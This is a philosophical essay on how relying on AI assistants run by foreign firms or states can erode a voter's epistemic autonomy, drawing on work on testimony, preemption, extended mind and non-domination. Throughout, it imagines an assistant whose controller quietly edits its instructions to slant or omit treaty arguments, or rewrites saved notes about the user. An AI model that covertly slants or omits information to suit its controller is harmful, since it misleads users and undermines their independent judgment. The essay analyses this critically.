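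Goldman's general rule is that a second opinion adds weight only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. With the numbers above, each independent source that says yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so three of them turn even odds into 64 to 1. A follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. This is true even of someone who repeats the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, if he does so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong.

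Three assistants that give the same answer may have learned from much the same text, and a newspaper that seems to confirm it may have a reporter who asked one of them. Ana does better to pick sources whose controllers want different things. If an assistant from a country that wants the treaty and one from a country that opposes it both say that nobody can appeal the panel's rulings, at least their agreement does not come from a shared interest.

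Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts think fundamental. An assistant's nearest equivalent is its test scores. These can show competence, but a high score in medicine or mathematics may also lead Ana to trust the assistant more on the treaty, where nobody has tested it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trust in AI systems should rest on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. They work at Google, which makes its own assistant, but their proposal would help Ana if people outside the firms could check whether assistants meet these standards.

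Goldman advises that if Ana knows only that one expert has a reason to mislead and the other does not, she should trust the one who does not. Interests can distort sincere opinions too. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, but it would be rash to ignore the gap.

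An AI model has no salary or career, while the firm that trains it has shareholders and a home government. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions freedom from social and economic pressure as one attraction of relying on AI, but only the model has that freedom. Ana can easily find out where the firm has its headquarters and that the government there signed the treaty. It is much harder for her to find out whether either fact has affected the answer on her screen.

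Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that a repaired car runs again. Users can check many of an assistant's answers this way, such as recipes and repair instructions. But the treaty's effect on food prices will show only years after the vote. Ana could ask about older treaties whose effects are now known, but the assistant has probably read how they turned out, so she would learn little about its judgment from a right answer.

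An assistant's average record can also obscure how well it answers *staked* questions, meaning those whose answers its controller has an interest in. Suppose that 5% of Ana's questions are staked.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Assistant is right | Ana alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Staked | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 92.75% | 70% |

The assistant's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or 92.75%. If Ana lets it decide everything, her accuracy rises by nearly 23 points overall but falls by 20 points on the questions in which its controller has a stake. The assistant could be right on 50% of those questions without crude lying, simply by always giving the answer its controller preferred, if that answer happened to be true half the time.

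### Setting one's own reasons aside

A well-known argument in epistemology implies that Ana should defer anyway. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the *preemption thesis*, which she adapts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The thesis is that when an authority for me believes something, that fact replaces my other reasons on the matter instead of joining them. I still have those reasons, but I stop weighing them. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being late. Zagzebski thinks I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She allows that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority in this sense, though a weaker one than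 a person, so an assistant presumably could be one too.

The main support for the thesis is the *track-record argument*. Raz imagines an investor with an adviser who is right more often than he is about whether to sell shares. If the investor gives his own opinion some weight, he will sometimes overrule the adviser, and in those cases he will err at his own higher rate instead of the adviser's. He matches the adviser's record only by always following the advice. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict which of two lights would flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right in 62.5% of cases. Rats predict green every time and are right in 75% of cases.

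Deference also has a political defence. *Facing Epistemic Authorities (2021)* argues that the habit of thinking critically about everything encourages conspiracy theories, and that laypeople should typically defer to experts without using their own reasons on the subject.

Ana would reach the same conclusion from the table, because 92.75% is far better than 70%. A defender of preemption could answer that the assistant is not an authority on questions in which its controller has a stake, since Raz's argument covers only the range of cases in which the adviser does better. That is correct, but Ana can use it only if she knows which cases fall within that range.

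In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) objects that other policies beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows that it is wrong. But that policy works only if Ana uses her own knowledge. Zagzebski holds that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognize the advice as outrageous only by weighing it against what she already knows, which preemption rules out.

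The exception for outrageous advice would not help Ana much anyway. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of experts who forecast that it will rain millstones tomorrow, which anybody would reject, but an assistant that played down an arbitration clause would sound reasonable.

Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that the preemption thesis goes especially wrong when the layperson and the authority already agree. If Ana has good reasons for thinking the panel's rulings final, and the assistant says the same, it would be odd for her to replace those reasons with its word. Preemption also leaves people badly placed if they later lose faith in the authority because, as Lackey argues, someone who has deferred for years will have ignored most of the contrary evidence and will have little left to reason with. Her later paper *Preemption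 and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the problem of experts who exploit the people who trust them. The thesis still has defenders, including Hexsel, who argues for a narrower version in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*.

Arnon Keren accepts that authorities can replace our reasons but thinks the track-record argument fails to show it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, he points out that an investor must either sell or keep his shares, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. Suppose that Ana's questions are all yes-or-no and that her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. If she believes an answer only when she and the assistant agree, she will be wrong on about 2% of the ordinary questions she settles, against 5% if she always defers. On the staked questions she settles, she will be wrong 30% of the time instead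 of 50%, and she need not know which questions are staked. The drawback is that she leaves about a third of all questions open, and the assistant was right about most of those. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also advise suspending judgment, and that Ana should follow that advice too. But Ana's assistant might be the source least likely to advise it on a staked question.

The appeal of suspending judgment also depends on how well laypeople can tell good experts from bad ones. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether tests like Goldman's reliably give laypeople a better justified view. Ana can keep an open mind about food prices for weeks, but on election day she must still vote or stay at home.

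Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. Jurors do this when each side calls its own expert. She says laypeople who cannot tell which adviser is right can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. That may work for human advisers, but AI assistants are generally patient and clear whoever controls them, so these qualities will not help Ana pick out a slanted one.

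### Deferring with exceptions

Lange applies the same debate to AI and thinks the objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their own reasons into account. He also worries that a system that returns only a verdict leaves the user with no reasons, but this applies more to a program for reading X-rays than to Ana's assistant, which will give reasons when she asks.

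On Lange's *total-evidence view*, an AI system's output is one reason among the user's others, though often a weighty one. He turns this into a rule. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which testing has validated the system. An assistant's good results on tax questions do not cover international arbitration.
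- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees, as the economist might.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Ana's sister, who works in customs, may know that the port cannot handle more grain.

This advice is sensible, and it is stricter than it looks because Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. But it has a gap when the controller has a stake in the answer. A motive for bias is not in itself evidence of bias, so Ana could know all about the firm's government and still have no ground for holding back under the second item. The fourth item applies only if the system overlooked something, which it has not done if somebody instructed it to play down the arbitration clause. When none of the four items applies, under Lange's rule she should defer. The rule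 would serve her better with a fifth ground for holding back, taken from Goldman, for questions on which the controller stands to gain from a particular answer.

### Choosing whom to trust

Ana can also keep some control over her beliefs by deciding for herself whom to trust, based on reasons she has gathered. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, calls this *meta-autonomy* and contrasts it with the servility of accepting every claim to authority at face value. If Ana knows why she trusts a source, she can stop trusting it when those reasons no longer hold.

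According to Nguyen, an outsider can judge experts in fields that have a *litmus test*, a result that anyone can assess, such as whether an axe-thrower hits the target or whether planes stay in the air. Trust can then spread to fields without such a test. Nuclear engineering produces working reactors and depends on theoretical physics, so a layperson has some reason to trust the physicists. Distrust can spread to a discipline in the same way when the fields that rely on it start to fail.

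Nguyen admits that this control is distant. Ana can come to trust or distrust a whole field, but she cannot tell which of its individual claims to doubt. Official licences do not settle whether to trust a field, because a corrupt field can issue them too. Nguyen's example is Scientology, which licenses its own experts. Moral and political questions have no obvious litmus test.

The chain of trust is also easier to break with an assistant. Reactors would not work if the physics behind them were badly wrong, but an assistant can give good answers about tax and bad ones about a treaty. Nguyen points out that when we delegate to people whose reasoning we cannot follow, we rely on their integrity and their wish to get things right. With an assistant, we rely partly on the firm's integrity. So Ana might choose her assistant carefully, for good reasons, and still be servile, though only about the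 treaty.

### When the stakes are hidden

Some stakes are easy to guess, such as a government's interest in its own treaty, but others are not. For example, the firm might be bidding for a contract that depends on the treaty, and Ana would have no way of knowing.

Disagreement with the assistant is only a weak clue to Ana that its controller's interests have shaped an answer. On the same assumptions as before, she and the assistant disagree on 32% of ordinary questions and 50% of staked ones. But ordinary questions are so much more common that only about 8% of their disagreements concern staked questions, and the assistant is right in about 85% of all disagreements. If Ana overruled it whenever they disagreed, she would be right far less often than if she always deferred.

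She could instead suspect a whole class of questions, such as any that touch the firm's country or business. If she then relies on her own judgment, her accuracy rises by 20 points on each staked question and falls by 25 on each ordinary one she suspects. This improves her record only if more than five in nine of the questions she suspects are staked. If she has another source that is right 90% of the time and has no stake, switching to it raises her accuracy by 40 points on each staked question and lowers it by 5 on each ordinary one. That improves her record as long as she suspects fewer than eight ordinary questions for every staked one.

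People therefore lose little by distrusting the assistant if they have a good independent source, and much more if they don't. A sensible user can rely on the assistant for recipes and spreadsheets, but check a second source on any question that somebody powerful might care about, even when the assistant's answer looks fine. Recent independent tests for slant could help her decide which answers to check, if they cover the topic. The figures above count every question equally, but Ana may reasonably spend an evening checking one answer about the treaty and no time checking a hundred about cooking.

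### Human experts have interests too

An economist on the news may work for a grain importer. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls such cases *strategic expertise contexts* and argues that they are everywhere. In these contexts, an expert knows much more than a layperson, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for caution. Doctors and patients, mechanics and drivers, and politicians and voters can all be in this position. Guerrero notes that expertise adds a difficulty, because the layperson cannot easily judge whether the expert's claim is plausible or find a non-expert to confirm it.

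A source's interests alone don't erode autonomy, since a patient can sensibly rely on a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation. She knows the fee can affect the surgeon's advice about whether to operate, and she can ask a doctor who would earn nothing from the operation. Licensing and liability also restrain the surgeon. Similarly, Ana can look up who employs the economist, and tomorrow's guest may work for somebody who wants the opposite result.

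Human experts have different interests, so the mistakes those interests cause partly cancel out across a population. But a mistake that suits an assistant's controller may reach everyone who asks that assistant.

But human experts can be just as biased. Goldman points out that a bias can affect a whole discipline, and that outsiders will then struggle to detect it or to know how much weight to give the experts' agreement. If every trade economist in Ana's country depended on exporters for research money, she would be no better off relying on them than on the assistant. The assistant might even be her best independent source on some questions, such as a scandal in her own government that the firm has no reason to care about.

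The surgeon's patient and Ana both rely on sources with interests, but the patient knows which advice to treat with caution, and Ana may not. Relying on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when its errors favor its controller's interests and she cannot tell which questions are affected.

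## Extended cognition and assistants that take part in a user's thinking

The theories of testimony and expertise treat an assistant as a source that tells Ana things she can believe or reject. This fits when she asks about the treaty's notice period, but it fits less well when she types in a half-formed worry about the arbitration panel, the assistant turns it into a sharper objection, she answers it, and after forty minutes she holds a view she could not have reached alone that evening. Some philosophers of mind would say that part of her thinking took place outside her head. If they are right, a firm that changes the assistant may be changing how she thinks, which sounds much worse than changing the information it gives her.

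### The parity principle and Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Rotating a block mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the block will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Under their *parity principle*, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

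Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes new information. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. If an otherwise identical Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have a different belief, although nothing inside his body would differ.

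A tool counts as part of a person's mind only if the person relies on it in certain ways. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers call the need for past endorsement arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. With an assistant, these conditions need to be tested both for a fresh answer and for a note in the long-term memory that some assistants keep about their users.

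| Feature of Otto's notebook | A fresh answer about the treaty | A saved note about Ana's views |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted as a matter of course | Only if she rarely forms a view without asking | Yes, if the software adds it to every relevant conversation |
| Easy to consult | Yes | Yes, though she may never look at it |
| Automatically endorsed | Depends how trusting she is | Depends whether she knows it is there |
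| Endorsed in the past | No | Only if she dictated or approved it |

If beliefs held outside the head did not require past endorsement, Ana would already believe whatever the assistant was about to say about Article 14. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, report that critics call this kind of overextension of the mind "cognitive bloat". One proposed remedy is to count a tool as part of the mind only if the person and the tool continuously influence each other. A long exchange about the treaty arguably meets that standard better than Otto's notebook does, because each message depends on the last.

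The saved notes come closest to Otto's case. If Ana tells the assistant to remember that she distrusts panels whose decisions can't be appealed, the note is there because she endorsed it. If the software sums up her conversations unprompted and records that she leans towards No, that is more like someone else writing in Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in the notebook, but leave the question open.

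Under the automatic endorsement condition, the more readily Ana accepts what the assistant tells her, the stronger the case that it is part of her mind. If she checks its answers against the treaty, it stays outside her mind. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, but Ana did not write the assistant's answers. So an assistant could become part of someone's mind even if her autonomy is weak.

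Clark has since compared systems like ChatGPT with human minds in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark ask whether a language model could itself have something like Otto's notebook. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. A separate program searches 58 of his publications for relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt.

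They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system because its model only receives passages that another program has fetched, whereas Otto reaches for his notebook himself. They call this the *agency problem*. The co-authors disagree about how much it matters, and newer models that start their own searches avoid it.

The agency problem also bears on Ana, because software may choose which notes about her to add to a conversation. When she asks about tariffs, for example, it determines whether her distrust of panels is relevant. Smart and colleagues consider a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto. They think Otto's mind might still extend to the notebook if George acts on his requests or anticipates his needs, but the software that chooses Ana's notes belongs to the firm.

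*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category called *midtended cognition*, between creation that a person directs from within and the use of outside resources to extend her thinking. ScienceBlog reports that Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, worries less about chatbots giving people errors than about a darker kind of shared thinking, in which people hallucinate together with a chatbot.

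### Beliefs that somebody else put there

A belief may not be Ana's own even if it is entirely inside her head. J. Adam Carter's *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* starts from an example by Keith Lehrer. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Most epistemologists say he does not know the temperature, and a common explanation is that he lacks a good reason for his belief.

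Carter therefore imagines a deluxe device that also makes Truetemp believe a good reason and base his belief on it. He still doesn't seem to know. Nor does he seem to know when a further model rewires his mind so that the belief comes from what looks like his own ability. Carter concludes that a device could supply all the usual ingredients of knowledge and Truetemp would still not know, because he lacks autonomy. An assistant can do something roughly similar to the deluxe device in ordinary use. If Ana doubts its claim about the panel and asks for a reason, it will give her one, and her doubt may go away. Unlike Truetemp, she is free to reject the reason.

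Carter argues that a belief's autonomy depends on its history. Suppose a woman reads in a book that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro, and scientists then brainwash another woman, Beth, until her mind matches the reader's exactly. Their minds are now the same, but only the reader knows who the scribe was, so the difference must lie in how they came by the belief. Asking whether a person would still accept her belief if she learned its origin is not an adequate test. Truetemp, whose beliefs about the temperature come from a device implanted in his head, would be happy with them if he admired cyborgs, and somebody with a childhood grudge against weather forecasters might reject a good belief because it came from one.

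In Carter's final version, a belief fails to be autonomous only if both of these are true:

- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted her cognitive competences.
- Because of this, she cannot easily enough shed it.

Competences are abilities to reach the truth when one is in proper shape and well placed to use them. If a drunk Truetemp agrees to each belief that the surgeons offer to install, he uses his faculties but not his competences. The same is true of a sober Truetemp who decides by coin toss in a room without books or a computer. "Preempted" refers here to the case of a device that surgeons implant in infancy, before the child has any competences to bypass, and is unrelated to Zagzebski's thesis about authority.

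If Truetemp examined his device, found it reliable and freely kept the belief, he might well know the temperature, so Carter requires that the belief be hard to shed. Carter includes the words "easily enough" so that a belief still counts as hard to shed if Truetemp could lose it only by a fluke, such as a lightning strike that rewires his brain.

On this view, consent makes no difference to knowledge. A man who chooses to take drugs is responsible for the car crash that follows, but a Truetemp who agreed to his operation knows no more about the temperature than one who didn't, unless he also learned how the device works. So Ana doesn't gain knowledge from her assistant just because she chose it and accepted its terms of service.

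Duncan Pritchard replies that knowledge needs no separate autonomy condition. On virtue accounts of knowledge, a person knows something only if she gets it right through her own cognitive ability, and Pritchard argues that this already excludes beliefs that bypass that ability. He adds that what the surgeon puts in Truetemp's head is a belief only in the loose everyday sense. Carter devised the rewired Truetemp to defeat appeals to ability, so Pritchard's reply depends largely on whether an ability that somebody else installs can be a person's own. Pritchard also thinks that a badly acquired belief can become a person's own if she later integrates it with her other beliefs.

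Tweedt (2022), in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's book, suggests that autonomy may simply be part of what makes a belief justified, or part of what makes it a belief at all. Tweedt also sees a problem with the part of Carter's condition that concerns how easily a belief can be shed. A device could rewire Truetemp so thoroughly that he dropped the beliefs it gave him whenever he met strong counterevidence. Those beliefs would be easy to shed and so autonomous by Carter's condition, although Carter says that they are not. Tweedt would keep only the part of the condition that concerns a belief's history.

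Both versions lead to much the same conclusion about Ana. She reads the assistant's answers, understands them and can object, so most of what she learns from it is her own by Carter's standard. The hard case, which is closer to the room without books, arises if the assistant is her only source and someone has removed the arguments against the treaty from its answers. She can then think clearly but is badly placed to judge. She could still give up the belief after reading a newspaper, unless she asks the assistant whether the newspaper's arguments are any good.

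*Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (Carter 2017), an earlier paper, is about aids to thinking more generally. A drug that slows Alzheimer's disease seems to help a patient direct her own thinking, whereas a healthy person who takes the stimulant modafinil to concentrate seems to give up some of that direction. Carter thinks that how well the person has integrated the aid with the rest of her thinking matters more than whether it restores or enhances her abilities. Integration takes time. According to Tweedt, Carter's book allows that an implanted skill can become a person's own once she has learned where it goes wrong. Ana can also learn where her assistant goes wrong, but the next update may make what she has learned out of date.

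### Authorship of one's thinking

In *Cognitive Sovereignty*, Konigsberg defines the term as a person's capacity to keep genuine authorship over how they reach their beliefs, judgments and conclusions, and divides it into three abilities. *Displacement detection* is noticing when a tool is doing one's reasoning instead of supplying material for it. *Process connection* is staying engaged with the evidence and uncertainty behind a conclusion. *Authorship discrimination* is telling a conclusion one reached oneself from one absorbed from a fluent source and endorsed afterwards.

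Konigsberg treats the extended mind thesis as the strongest objection to the worry that assistants undermine autonomy, since someone who thinks with an assistant might be no worse off than someone who thinks with a notebook. Part of the reply is that a notebook stores beliefs its owner already has, whereas an assistant produces arguments she never made, by a process she cannot inspect. This is not decisive, because hunches also come from processes nobody can inspect, and people count them as their own. Konigsberg is more persuasive in saying that, wherever the thinking happens, it matters whether the person could still do it without the tool.

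Konigsberg cites two studies by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by an average of four points, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Konigsberg thinks the participants could not distinguish what they had worked out from what the AI had worked out for them. Another possible explanation is that they trusted its answers too much. Nobody has yet built a measure of cognitive sovereignty, and Konigsberg admits that the people who have lost most of it may be the least able to tell.

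Authorship would be too strict as a general test of autonomy. Luna did none of the reasoning when her chemist friend told her the formula of caffeine, and this did her no harm. Konigsberg accepts that adopting an AI's reasoning can be rational for someone who is competent to evaluate it and does so deliberately, but Ana doesn't need such competence to rely on a good lawyer.

Authorship matters to Ana for a narrower reason. Suppose a newspaper reveals in June that the firm told the assistant in May to play down the arbitration clause. If Ana remembers which of her opinions came from her May conversations with the assistant, she can reconsider them. If she can no longer tell them apart from her other opinions, she won't know which ones to reconsider.

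### Hostile scaffolding

People's readiness to think with outside help also leaves them open to exploitation. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, define *cognitive scaffolding* as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task, such as a month planner or a jacket hung on the bathroom door as a reminder to dress smartly. Scaffolding is *benign* when it serves the interests of the person attempting the task, and *hostile* when it undermines her interests and serves someone else's. Their main examples of hostile scaffolding are electronic gambling machines and the systems casinos use to manage them.

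An assistant that misleads Ana because its training text included little in her language is bad scaffolding, but it is hostile only if somebody gains. The definition does not mention intentions, so if an accident of training made the assistant play down the arbitration clause, and this harmed Ana and benefited the firm, the assistant would be hostile scaffolding even if nobody planned it. Hostility also depends on the task, so the same assistant can be benign for tax forms and hostile for the referendum.

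Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding *deep* when it does much of the computation itself, as a slide rule does, and *shallow* when it is little more than a cue, like a road sign. An assistant that weighs arguments is very deep scaffolding, so a slant can affect a lot of work that the user doesn't see. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett adds that viewing cognition as extended reveals a wider range of vulnerabilities that can be exploited. *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot companions and identifies the company that profits from lonely users as the party that benefits.

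The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that hostile scaffolding is a serious problem, because sharing a resource helps keep it reliable and exploiting people this way would seldom be worthwhile. Both reasons are weaker for assistants. Ana's compatriots use the same assistant but don't see her conversations with it, so nobody else notices a bad answer and complains. Adding a sentence to a system prompt takes almost no effort, although a firm that got caught might lose customers.

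### When the assistant changes overnight

Suppose the firm edits the assistant's instructions a week before the vote so that it no longer brings up the arbitration panel when Ana asks it to test her reasoning, and she doesn't notice the change.

If the assistant is part of Ana's thinking, the edit resembles interference with her mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Tesink and colleagues work out what this would mean for the right to *mental integrity*, which appears in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Tearing out the page with the museum's address just after Otto says he wants to go there could infringe his right as much as tampering with Inga's brain would infringe hers. They do not argue that the mind extends. But if it does, Ana need not show that the assistant told her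 anything false, because the edit alone would wrong her.

This view has drawbacks. Firms update their assistants constantly, and every update made without users' consent would count as interference, even one that corrected a mistake. A surgeon who improved Inga's memory without asking would also wrong her. The right could protect only people who rely on an assistant as Otto relies on his notebook, but then Ana would lose its protection by checking the assistant's answers.

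If an assistant were part of a user's mind, she would find it harder to complain that it misled her, since its output would be partly her own thought. Otto, who uses a notebook as his memory in Clark and Chalmers's example, cannot accuse the notebook of lying. Clark and Chalmers do allow that a person's beliefs may be partly in the mind of someone with interests of his own, such as her accountant. But when an accountant falsifies the books, it is more natural to say that he deceived his client than that he altered her mind.

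If the assistant is not part of Ana's thinking, then one of her sources has become less candid. Updates to it are no longer alarming, since a newspaper can change its editor without altering its readers' minds. But this view leaves the same gap as with the slanted summary, because the edited assistant asserts nothing false and only leaves out the panel. Ana concludes that her reasoning has survived a test, without knowing that the test was made easier.

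These theories also don't easily explain what would be wrong with rewriting the notes the assistant keeps about Ana. Under them, the rewriting would count as a source misreporting Ana's opinions to her, which leaves out that she was using the notes to remember those opinions.

Ana can object to the firm's change without settling where her mind ends. Timms and Spurrett point out that thinking can depend on scaffolding even if the mind stays inside the head. Whether or not her mind extends beyond her head, the firm has changed a process she uses to reach her conclusions.

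Other people also shape how we reason. Parents do so long before their children can object, and few adults could undo all of that influence. But adults can examine their upbringing with abilities it gave them, and their parents cannot revise it the week before a referendum, as a firm could revise its assistant.

Ana can protect herself by noticing the change or by reversing its effects. If she writes down her view and her reasons before she asks, or keeps last month's conversation, she may notice that the panel is missing. If she learns of the edit only later, she can still go back over the question with the treaty and her sister, if she knows which conclusions to reopen. A user who keeps no record and does all her checking with the same assistant can do neither. Reliance on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when another party can alter how she reasons and she would not notice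 the change and could not undo it.

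## What control by a foreign company or state adds

Suppose the firm behind Ana's assistant never interferes with its answers. The assistant mentions the arbitration panel whenever it is relevant, and nobody at the firm or in its government tries to influence Ana before the referendum. Some political philosophers think she still has a complaint, because the firm could have slanted the answers and she could not have stopped it.

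### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended this idea for decades as *non-domination*. Coady counted freedom from domination as part of thinking for oneself, whereas Pettit holds that it is what makes a person free at all. The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave with an easygoing master might do as he pleased most days but was still a slave, because he acted by his master's permission.

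Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists the ways of interfering in a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes deceiving a person about an option and manipulating how she understands it. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them talk freely at election time. The workers have some latitude, but they depend on the employer's goodwill, whether or not they know it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over her was unfree at the time.

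The firm cannot take Yes or No off Ana's ballot, but it can misrepresent them, so her vote fits Pettit's account as it stands. Her beliefs fit less neatly, since people don't pick what to believe from a list of options. Hamilton (2025) extends the account to thought in *Digital Domination*. He argues that whoever runs the algorithms that choose people's advertisements and social media posts can shape what users think as well as what they do. One of his examples is the fear in the United States that China could use TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owned, to promote or hide posts. Americans would have had no means of holding ByteDance to account. Hamilton accepts that recent research has eased some fears about how these algorithms affect people's politics, but he thinks the power compromises freedom whether or not anyone uses it.

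Kreuder (2025), in *Grok, Is This True?*, applies the idea to chatbots. He compares their users to a medical student whose capricious uncle pays the tuition. The uncle may never withdraw the money, but the student has to live with the possibility. Chatbot users likewise depend on the preferences of whoever can edit the chatbot's prompts. Kreuder recalls Socrates' worry that writing would weaken memory, and thinks chatbots are more troubling than books because a chatbot's owner can change its answers.

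In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) argues that the liberties people need to function as equals in society increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account because regulation is ineffective. Since everyone needs these liberties, she concludes that AI dominates every citizen of a modern digital society.

If that is right, it's hard to see what is special about Ana's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a worry about "cheap domination", meaning theories on which domination is everywhere and so not worth complaining about. For example, a naturally persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings, but it would be odd to say that she dominates them all. One reply is to count only what she could do without risking punishment. Fraud laws limit the persuasive person's power, and Ana's sister, who could also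 lie to her about the treaty, would risk damaging their relationship.

### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) makes a more basic objection. He thinks what people really resent about masters and tyrants is being their inferiors. Unequal power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is "tempered", for instance by being brief, limited to one area of life or easy to escape. Kolodny also argues that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable. Any group might band together and interfere with you, so if the bare possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated.

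Pettit replies by distinguishing what an agent can do from what merely might happen. Someone who can interfere with you now has power over you, however unlikely they are to use it. But if someone might one day acquire such power, you have reason to worry only in proportion to how likely that is.

This distinction applies to assistants. The firm that controls Ana's assistant can edit the system prompt this afternoon, so its power over her is actual. A hostile billionaire might buy the firm next year, but that is only a risk. The firm's government is a harder case. If the law already lets it order changes to the assistant, it has power over Ana now. If it would need a new law, its power is closer to a risk, but only slightly closer if it could pass that law within a week.

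Kolodny's theory doesn't fit Ana's case well. He holds that a person can be inferior only to other people, not to a company, though she might be inferior to the executives who run it. On Pettit's reading, subordination also requires that somebody notice the difference in power. An executive who quietly slanted the summary, and whom Ana had never heard of, would dominate her but not clearly subordinate her.

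### Why unused power matters to belief

None of this shows that unused power damages anyone's thinking. A Roman slave could reason as well as his master. If Ana's assistant is accurate and she has checked it, her beliefs seem to be her own.

Foreign control can weaken Ana's reasons for trusting her assistant. People often trust a source partly because it would face consequences if it lied. Ana believes the label on a medicine without testing the tablets, and she can justify this by pointing out that a company that mislabelled them would end up in court. She can't say the same about her assistant's account of the treaty if nobody could penalise the firm for slanting it. She would then have to rely on the firm's goodwill, which she cannot observe, and its past record, which is weak evidence on questions where it has a stake.

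Accountability also helps after something has gone wrong. A court or regulator that can demand the firm's records could establish that the instructions changed on 3 May and what they contained. Ana would then know which of her conversations to review.

Unchecked power therefore takes away one good reason for Ana to rely on the assistant and one way of repairing the damage, but it doesn't make her beliefs false or foreign to her. She can make up for some of this by checking more answers herself, so how much autonomy she loses depends on how heavily she relies on the assistant and what other information she has.

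### Whether she can simply leave

Ana can open a different assistant in under a minute. The political theorist Frank Lovett argued that if someone can easily leave a relationship, their dependence on it is probably too low for domination. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) make a similar argument about coercion in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it, the makers have not coerced you as long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers.

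Hamilton gives two replies on behalf of social media users. First, leaving is too hard, because companies such as Google collect data through email and other services that people need for work. This reply is weaker for assistants, at least while several good ones compete. Second, people who leave still live with politicians and laws chosen partly under the influence of everyone else's feeds. Suppose that 30% of voters rely on one assistant and a slant moves 4% of them from No to Yes. That shifts 1.2% of all voters, enough to turn a 51–49 win for No into a 50.2–49.8 win for Yes. Ana could not change this result by switching to another assistant. But losing a vote is different from losing control of her own beliefs.

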